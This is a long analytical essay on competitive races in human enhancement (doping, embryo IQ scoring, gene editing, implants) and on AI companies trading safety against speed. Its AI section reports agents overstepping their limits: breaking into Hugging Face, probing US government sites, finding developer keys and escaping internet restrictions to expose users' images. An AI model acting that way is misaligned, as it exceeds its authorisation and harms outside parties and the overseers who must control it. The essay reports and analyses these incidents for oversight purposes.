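In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch drew attention to positional goods, whose value to a person depends on having more of them than other people. Height is largely positional. Five extra centimetres may win a basketball player a place on the team, but if every player grew by five centimetres, the coach would pick the same people. Resistance to malaria is not positional, because it protects people even if everyone has it. Many enhancements are partly positional. A better memory helps someone beat other applicants for a job and also do the job.

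In a hypothetical contest, two equally good athletes compete for a prize of 100. A drug guarantees victory over a rival who hasn't taken it, but harms the user's health by the equivalent of 15. If both take it, they are evenly matched again.

| | Rival stays clean | Rival takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete stays clean | Athlete 50, rival 50 | Athlete 0, rival 85 |
| Athlete takes the drug | Athlete 85, rival 0 | Athlete 35, rival 35 |

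Each athlete gains 35 by taking the drug, whatever the rival does, so both take it. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the harm to their health leaves them 15 worse off than if both had stayed clean. They would make the same choice as long as that harm was below 50. In the race between two AI companies, the loss came from the chance of an accident. Here the athletes pass the beneficial limit even though the drug works exactly as its maker promised and nobody has an accident.

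Each athlete is willing to pay up to 35 for the drug, so a single seller could charge each of the two almost that much and collect nearly 70, leaving them with almost nothing. Competition between sellers would lower the price and let the athletes keep more of the prize, but they would still damage their health.

In a bigger field, some athletes give up. If ten equal athletes compete for a prize of 100, six take the drug. Each of the six can expect about 16.7 from the prize and loses health worth 15. A seventh user could expect only 14.3, so the other four choose not to take it and have no chance of winning. Together, the six users lose health worth 90 to win the prize.

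The outcome also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Suppose the two athletes received 60 and 40 instead of 100 and nothing. If only one took the drug, that athlete would end up with 45, less than the 50 each could expect without it, so neither would take it. An organiser, employer or university can therefore weaken this kind of race by reducing the advantage of coming first.

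### Agar, Sparrow and their critics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what people can already reach. He opposes radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. He argues that more ability makes a life better up to a point, but that people value many activities because of what they demand of human beings. A runner with engineered legs who could finish a marathon in half an hour might no longer care much about the sport. Agar also worries that radically enhanced people might claim a higher moral status and feel entitled to sacrifice everyone else's interests.

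If Agar is right, no sharp line separates beneficial enhancement from enhancement that goes too far. A company that sells a slightly stronger product each year would have no obvious place to stop, and its customers would mostly compare themselves with other customers, who would be using stronger products too.

Robert Sparrow's objection is closer to the doping game. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), he describes an "enhanced rat race" in which rapidly improving technology leaves each enhanced generation at risk of losing out to the next. He argues in *Yesterday's child* (2019) that fast progress in gene editing would make enhanced children out of date. If each year's newborns got a genetic package worth one IQ point more than the previous year's, a 45-year-old would compete with 22-year-olds who had a 23-point advantage, and could not replace the genes chosen for them as an embryo.

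In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, on the site Bioethics Today, Julian Savulescu replies that Sparrow's argument rests on speculation about how fast gene editing will advance, and that Sparrow himself avoids calling such rapid progress likely. G. Owen Schaefer disputes that speed in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*. Savulescu's test case is life extension, which is difficult for Sparrow because someone who gains twenty healthy years still has them if people born later gain forty. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that supporters of enhancement must address rapid obsolescence, but does not think it settles the case against enhancement.

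Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that policy should separate enhancements that only give one person an edge over another from those that also benefit the user in other ways or help society. If the drug in the doping game were also worth 20 to each athlete in long-term health, both would end up with 55 by taking it, and competition would push them towards a good outcome. Bostrom and Savulescu have the better argument about disease resistance and healthy years of life, while Sparrow has the better one about height. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit of higher intelligence comes from being ahead of others.

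Savulescu has also argued that sport can enforce a limit without banning enhancement. In 2004 he and two colleagues proposed allowing drugs that are safe enough and testing athletes' health rather than testing for drugs. From 1997, cycling's governing body had used a similar rule, barring riders from racing for two weeks if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. No test could yet detect EPO, the hormone many riders injected to raise that figure, so the rule discouraged the most dangerous doses but left riders free to dope up to the limit. If such a rule cut the drug's harm to health from 15 to 5, both athletes would still take it and get 45 each. That is more than the 35 they would get without the rule, but less than the 50 they would get if neither took the drug.

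### Companies that score embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to implant. Clinics have long tested embryos for conditions such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Newer companies calculate polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict common diseases or traits such as height and intelligence.

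Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how quickly the embryo-selection industry abandoned its restraint. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with polygenic scores in 2021, and Orchid entered the market in 2023. Both predicted diseases but refused to sell predictions of IQ, height or eye colour, although they could easily have extended their technology to do so. In June 2025 a newcomer, Nucleus Genomics, began selling them. A month later another, Herasight, offered an IQ predictor that it said could add six to nine IQ points, depending on the number of embryos.

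Genomic Prediction kept its rule of reporting only health risks, but under a partnership with Nucleus, customers could forward its raw data to Nucleus for trait predictions. It could therefore earn a testing fee from couples who wanted a tall or clever child without selling them the trait prediction. Two companies had refused to sell trait scores, but this kept the scores off the market only until a third company saw an opening.

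The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is roughly:

*gain* = *k* × *s* × √*r*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, about 10.6 points, and *r* is the share of the variation in IQ among siblings that the score explains. *k* depends on the number of embryos and is 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the model Nucleus presented in September 2026 explained about 19% of the variation within families. For ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points, close to the company's own 7.2. Nucleus also published a figure of 14.3 points, which is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores. A couple who would otherwise have picked at random should expect to gain half of that.

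The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical, using an estimate that genes account for only 14% of the variation in IQ within families. Putting 14% into the formula still gives a gain of about six points, so the larger problem is that the score is a weak predictor for any one child. Even on Nucleus's figures, the top-scoring embryo has about a 30% chance of growing up less intelligent than a sibling with an average score. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry, not on children whose parents had used it to choose them.

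Health predictions can also mislead when a large relative reduction in risk is a small absolute one. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility specialists, gives an example in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026). Choosing an embryo by its score might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the child's risk would fall by just 0.12 percentage points. ASRM concludes that clinics should not offer polygenic screening outside research, and it places trait selection outside reproductive medicine.

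Competition has made these companies check each other. Astral Codex Ten reports that Herasight accused Genomic Prediction of publishing accuracy figures that did not come from comparisons within families, and Orchid of using age to improve its predictions of Alzheimer's disease. Herasight considered Nucleus too unreliable to include in its comparison. Nucleus's score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used 12 genetic variants and implied that they explained 3% to 6% of the variation, while the leading published score used 2.3 million and explained about 1%. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* claims the best performance on the market. The Astral Codex Ten post discloses that its writer has used Herasight's product, that the company asked him to write about its research, and that the post probably reflects Herasight's view better than its rivals'. Still, the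 dispute gave customers information they would not otherwise have had. But it was about who predicts IQ most accurately, and it gave no company a reason to stop predicting IQ.

Demand for embryo screening seems strong. In *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, Dolan (2026) reports that 61% of the 1,467 American participants in a new study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When choosing between two embryos, participants avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. In autumn 2025, the embryo-screening company Nucleus covered New York subway stations with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that such companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

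For couples already using IVF, the extra cost in 2025 was about $9,249 with Nucleus or $53,250 with Herasight. But IVF accounts for only 2% to 3% of American births. Astral Codex Ten, which strongly favours the technology, concedes that other parents might feel they had to use IVF to keep up. They would pay about $15,000 more, and the woman would go through weeks of hormones and two minor operations. If the children gained only an advantage over others in getting into good schools, most families, like the athletes, would have taken on the expense and treatment for no benefit.

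So far, little has stopped the companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025) says Nucleus avoids being classified as one by not recommending which embryo to implant and by presenting trait predictions as non-medical. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. The division can only recommend changes, and in December CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* found Nucleus still offering predictions of height and intelligence.

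Lawsuits are a weak check too. Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* reports that a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a case about a more established kind of embryo test because none of the patients claimed that their own test had been wrong or had caused a failed pregnancy. Parents who bought an IQ prediction would have even more trouble making such a claim, because they would have to wait years to learn how the child turned out and could never learn how the embryos they rejected would have done.

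### Why gene therapy companies called for a moratorium

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The three organisations represent the cell and gene therapy field, including its companies. Chief executives of therapy companies were among those behind the call, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year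 suspension of heritable human genome editing*.

ISCT (2025) gave three reasons for halting such editing: a lack of evidence that it is safe, little need for it while other therapies are advancing quickly, and no worldwide agreement on its ethics. The industry had publicly asked for a halt to a technology that some of its members would be well placed to develop, but it had less to lose from a halt than AI companies or embryo-scoring start-ups would.

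The medical market for embryo editing is tiny. If both parents carry one copy of a cystic fibrosis mutation, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is about one in 1,000, so ordinary embryo testing will nearly always find a healthy one. Only a few couples, such as those who both have the disease, would need editing.

The law had also already closed most of that market. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, notes that the United States, most of Europe and much of the rest of the world ban the practice. In the United States, Congress forbids the FDA to spend money reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company that backed the moratorium therefore gave up no lawful sales in the countries with bans.

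The third reason is reputation. These companies develop treatments that alter a living patient's cells without affecting descendants. The public may not distinguish these treatments from heritable editing, and one badly injured baby could frighten patients, investors and regulators away from both. The death of the teenager Jesse Gelsinger in an American gene therapy trial in 1999 had already set the field back for years. Supporting a moratorium was therefore probably good for business, so it is at most a mild case of restraint.

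The call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to PET's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. It came from companies with existing therapies to protect, which a new company does not have. Within six months of the call, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington had announced Preventive, a company with about $30 million to study whether editing embryos can be made safe. In KTVU Fox 2's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely says the company would first need to do a great deal of research on embryos in dishes. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may openly abandon the plan on safety grounds but are not required to.

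The three organisations repeated their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, still put lack of medical need first among their reasons for waiting. That argument works for preventing disease but not for enhancement, which nobody medically needs and which could attract many more customers. If editing became safe enough to raise a child's height or IQ, the industry would have far more to gain by changing its position.

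### The Enhanced Games and the products behind them

The Enhanced Games, a competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, took place in Las Vegas in May 2026. The organisers paid every competitor, a plan that Folsom (2026) reported beforehand in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format*. In the doping game, guaranteed pay weakens the pressure to take drugs only if it narrows the gap between winning and losing. The Games also offered large bonuses for beating world records, which widen that gap.

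The company behind them, Enhanced Group, also sells supplements and prescription products to the public. Two weeks after the event, Enhanced (2026) announced that the event's success was driving significant growth in this business. The company has an interest in telling investors this, but its plans are consistent with that claim. Edgeman (2026), in *Enhanced Group Bets on Live Entertainment With Deal for 77% Stake*, reports that it has added six peptides (short chains of amino acids) to its online prescription service and now ships supplements to 33 markets outside the United States. It is also buying most of a European concert promoter that sells over 12 million tickets a year, and hopes to sell health products to the ticket buyers.

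The Games earned $30 million from sponsors in 2026. Even with the promoter's profits included, Enhanced expects to lose $40 million this year before interest, tax and depreciation. It plans to cut the next event from six hours to three, with fewer athletes and lower prize costs. The company has more room to grow by selling to ordinary customers than by staging races, but those customers' safety is harder to monitor. Doctors can examine a few dozen athletes before and after a competition, but this provides hardly any evidence about what a peptide does to a healthy office worker who takes it for ten years.

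Sport has a common rule against doping, and Enhanced got round it by starting its own competition. The rule still has some force, because swimming's world governing body decided in 2025 that people who take part in such events can become ineligible for its own. That may not keep everyone away. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, interviewed an Olympic swimmer who competed in Las Vegas without taking drugs. Armstrong said that eight members of the US national team, some of them world champions or Olympic gold medallists, had asked him how to enter the next Games. They may have wanted the money rather than the drugs, but they would be competing against rivals who used drugs.

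The Games could also fail for lack of interest. Blacker (2026), in *Behind All The Narcissism And Histrionics*, called the event "ostentatiously hollow" and thought it was not really about sport. If spectators and sponsors lose interest, competition for their attention will have stopped the Games more effectively than anti-doping officials could, although the prescription business could continue without the event.

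### Brain implants

Brain implants are the clearest example of a technology that companies want to sell for enhancement but cannot yet. Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, has said that its implants should eventually help people keep pace with AI. For now, the company is testing them on people with severe paralysis, who use them to control a computer by thought. Its rivals Synchron and Precision Neuroscience also began with patients.

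There is good evidence that brain implants work for patients, though it comes from small trials. Neuralink's first participant could play chess and browse the internet soon after his operation in January 2024. Within weeks, most of the implant's threads had slipped out of his brain tissue, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor. By September 2025, twelve people had Neuralink implants. None of these trials shows that an implant would help a healthy person think better, or even use a computer faster than they can by hand.

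Neuralink needed the FDA's permission to start a human trial, however close its rivals were. Reuters reported that the FDA turned down its first request in 2022, partly because of concerns about the battery, the movement of the wires and whether surgeons could remove the device safely. The agency allowed the trial in May 2023. Neuralink's rivals have to satisfy the same agency, so a company that spends another year on safety does not risk losing the American market to one that has skipped that work.

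Medical review also makes it harder to sell surgery to healthy people. Someone who cannot move may accept a small risk of bleeding or infection for the chance to write a message, but a healthy customer gets much less in return. Companies may avoid this problem by selling devices that don't require surgery. The FDA generally does not review low-risk products sold to improve focus or relaxation without any claim to treat disease, so a headset sold this way can reach the market with much weaker evidence than an implant.

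### What licensing covers and what it misses

Most of the companies that might enhance people are already bound by the same licensing rules for drugs and devices. Before selling a product for a stated medical use, a firm has to satisfy the regulator that it is safe and effective for that use. This helps explain why brain implants have moved slowly while embryo scores went from being taboo to being advertised on the subway in a few months, although surgery also takes longer to develop than software. If the maker of a memory drug stops its trial because volunteers develop an abnormal heart rhythm, its rivals cannot sell a similar drug without running a trial of their own.

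Enforcement can take years. Foong (2026) reports in *At last* that the FDA won a permanent injunction in November 2026 against a group of Californian clinics over their stem cell treatments, in a case it began in 2018. Owners who expect to keep a clinic open for eight years may consider that long enough to make their money.

There are also legal ways round the rule. Once the FDA has approved a drug for an illness, American doctors can usually prescribe it for other purposes, including enhancement. Supplement makers do not need approval to start selling. Companies can sell genetic predictions as information, and customers can travel to countries with looser rules. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) called embryo scoring "in desperate need of regulation", and ASRM also wants a comprehensive framework. Oddly, a company that predicts intelligence can argue that it is not practising medicine,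 even though it might be treated as a medical business if it predicted diabetes.

Closing these gaps would do more to keep enhancement within safe limits than within beneficial ones. A drug regulator compares a product's benefits and risks for the person who takes it. By that test, the drug in the doping game looks worthwhile, because each athlete gains 35 by using it. The regulator would see the harm only by considering the combined effect on both athletes. Sports bodies do consider that effect, and can ban a drug from a contest even if it is fairly safe. No equivalent body runs the competition for university places and good jobs, so parents may still pay to raise their child's IQ score even if they think such spending is a waste for society as a whole.

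## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

The United States requires a licence to sell a brain implant but not to release an AI model, so AI companies largely decide how long to test. Since 2025 they have rushed some safety work and paused some training, but their reasons are harder to establish. A company that cuts testing from six months to one week may be hurrying to beat a rival, or it may have automated its tests or made only small changes to an earlier model.

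Four kinds of evidence would point to competition: internal documents that mention a rival, a launch date close to a rival's, testimony from people involved, and written rules that tie safeguards to what rivals do. A close launch date is weak evidence by itself, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose three rivals each launch a major model every 60 days. A company that picked a date at random would have about a 55% chance of launching within a week of at least one rival's launch. Testimony can also be unreliable, because former employees may have left in anger and executives may blame competition for choices they made freely.

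### Shorter tests and late safety reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. The company had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, but it gave some testers less than a week with its new o3 model. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said it took two months to discover some of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, since automated tests are faster but can miss dangers their designers didn't anticipate.

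OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into a single week to meet the date, and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

Several companies also published safety reports, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them, late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first report on the model about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI took about six weeks to publish a report after launching Grok 4 that July. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) records accusations that the company had lowered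 its standards to release faster, and notes that twelve former employees had told the court in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. A company that reports late may still have run its tests before release, but outsiders cannot check the work until the public is already using the model.

An internal memo is evidence that competition from Google changed OpenAI's schedule in December 2025. After Gemini 3 drew strong reviews, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in the memo to staff, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. According to newspaper reports, he told staff to improve ChatGPT and delay other products such as advertising, but did not tell them to test less.

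Together, these cases make it likely that competition has shortened safety testing at OpenAI. They don't show what the missing weeks would have found.

### Safety rules that refer to rivals

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company needs before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception under which it may adjust these requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, the company said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". The framework also requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk and to announce any adjustment publicly.

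Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a similar exception since 2024. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's framework states that some measures protect society only if every relevant company adopts them.

This reasoning is sound for some dangers but poor for others. Once a careless company has released a capable model, criminals can switch to it, so other companies' strict safeguards may achieve little. But if the danger is that an AI system will escape its developer's control, each company's system adds its own risk, and a second unsafe system makes an accident more likely however unsafe the first is.

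No company has announced using such an exception. If OpenAI used one, it would probably not break California's SB 53, because the law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, which includes the exception.

In 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers publicly released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get round human oversight. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its older framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it addressed were still theoretical. The future of the exception for rivals depends on that rewrite.

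Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a safety plan. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

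Anthropic's policy change is the clearest evidence so far that competition has weakened a safety commitment, because both the written policy and a founder's explanation of it give rivals as a reason. Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and the difficulty of measuring risk. The change does not show that the company went on to train a model the old policy would have stopped.

The promise to pause had lasted 29 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, found that companies' risk management was still mostly voluntary and that there was little evidence of how well it worked. Most of the companies' risk management frameworks are less than three years old, so nobody knows how long such promises usually last or how many would survive a serious commercial setback.

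### Four pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two pauses in the second half of 2026. Three affected reinforcement learning or other training already under way, and the fourth affected pretraining. Pretraining is the earlier and usually larger stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error as its developers reward good results.

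| Announcement | Trigger | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its models broke into another company's systems during a test | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models due for release; its largest run was also put on hold |
| Anthropic, early September | Two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models |
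| OpenAI, late September | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks, until January | Pretraining of its next model |

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent its two-week training pause strengthening its systems and testing them against attack. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said it would not charge customers for the increase. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new procedures that require staff to stop a run immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that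 an alert is a false alarm.

Anthropic at first said it did not need to slow down. Axios reported its view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had forced OpenAI to pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents from late July, one during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Because Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with, its pause is weak evidence that it was following OpenAI.

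OpenAI's September pause became public shortly after the company disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), relaying an American report, adds that an agent in training had slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

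In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). No rival announced a matching pause. The pause lasted eleven days, which is about an eighth of the lead for a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

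These first three pauses show that AI companies can stop valuable work at short notice. But all three came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence of how companies react to accidents than of whether they stop before reaching a safe limit. The companies also had commercial reasons to stop, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers while both companies were preparing to go public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

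The companies also disclosed these pauses late, which made it hard for rivals to respond. OpenAI's September pause was several days old when the public learned of it, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sustain restraint by responding to each other, but only if each finds out soon enough what the other is doing.

### Anthropic's delay in November

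The November delay is more unusual because no accident prompted it. Dario Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

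*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company announced several other measures at the same time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. According to 第一财经, it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

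Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. It is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that was three months ahead and stopped all work for six weeks would lose nearly half its lead. But Anthropic stopped only one stage of work on one model. One reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had made other sacrifices,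 such as moving researchers away from capability work. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's earlier training schedule to tell whether the pause changed its plans.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which would be worth roughly $100 billion at its valuation ten days earlier. Strine and Tallarita both expected shareholders to press companies to put profit before safety, and this first test suggested the opposite. The evidence is thin, because it covers one morning's trading and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. If investors did think that the delay made Anthropic more valuable, the delay may have been good business rather than restraint.

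Rivals responded with proposals rather than delays of their own. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that common standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Their plan was less detailed than Amodei's and did not mention government, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes OpenAI's response as echoing Anthropic's call for guardrails. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that Google DeepMind was releasing Gemini models faster. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed this partly to AI's growing role in building AI, according to 凤凰网.

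### How much time does the delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates it.

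The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic repeated it for every new model. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the takeoff period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same forecasting group and estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on the same uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

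These delays are short by Amodei's own standard. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then, but he considers current models worth studying closely. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not provide an extra year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would be a better description. He assumes that AI will need about six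 more generations to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six of them would total only 12 weeks.

The two-to-three-day estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared the company will be for them. If 100 engineers spend a year on safety instead of building new models, they add 100 person-years of safety work, regardless of the training date. Better protection for the weights could also stop someone from stealing a dangerous model. The benefit of the delay therefore depends largely on what Anthropic's staff achieve during it and whether they stay in their new jobs afterwards.

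### The race to the top

Amodei's broader answer to the problem of competition is what he calls the race to the top. In his November essay, he describes several ways one careful company can improve the others. Rivals can adopt its published safety techniques, its risk reports can help the public oversee the industry, and its good practices can attract staff whom other companies also want.

Amodei gives the most detail on recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions that nobody coordinates.

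The race to the top can spread a safety practice only if the staff and customers it attracts are worth more than the practice costs. In an invented example, a practice costs $30 million a year, and a company without it loses 20 researchers who would each be worth $2 million a year to it. The company gains $10 million a year by adopting the practice. If the practice is instead a delay that costs $500 million in sales, keeping those 20 researchers is worth far too little to justify it. The race to the top should therefore work better for outside evaluators, monitoring tools and published reports than for long pauses.

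The history of safety frameworks fits this pattern but doesn't prove that the mechanism caused it. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such documents. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and at another summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks. Rivals may have been copying Anthropic, satisfying governments, or both. Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, and rivals could copy that too.

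Anthropic's more expensive decisions have had less visible influence. It finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Amodei defended his record in October, his examples included holding back Anthropic's Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. These decisions support his claim that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission, but they don't show that its rivals gave up any.

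Amodei admits that the "race to the top" strategy has a tension. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that isn't leading can still have some of this influence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that, if so, Anthropic has less reason to accept the danger that comes with leading. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race to superintelligence.

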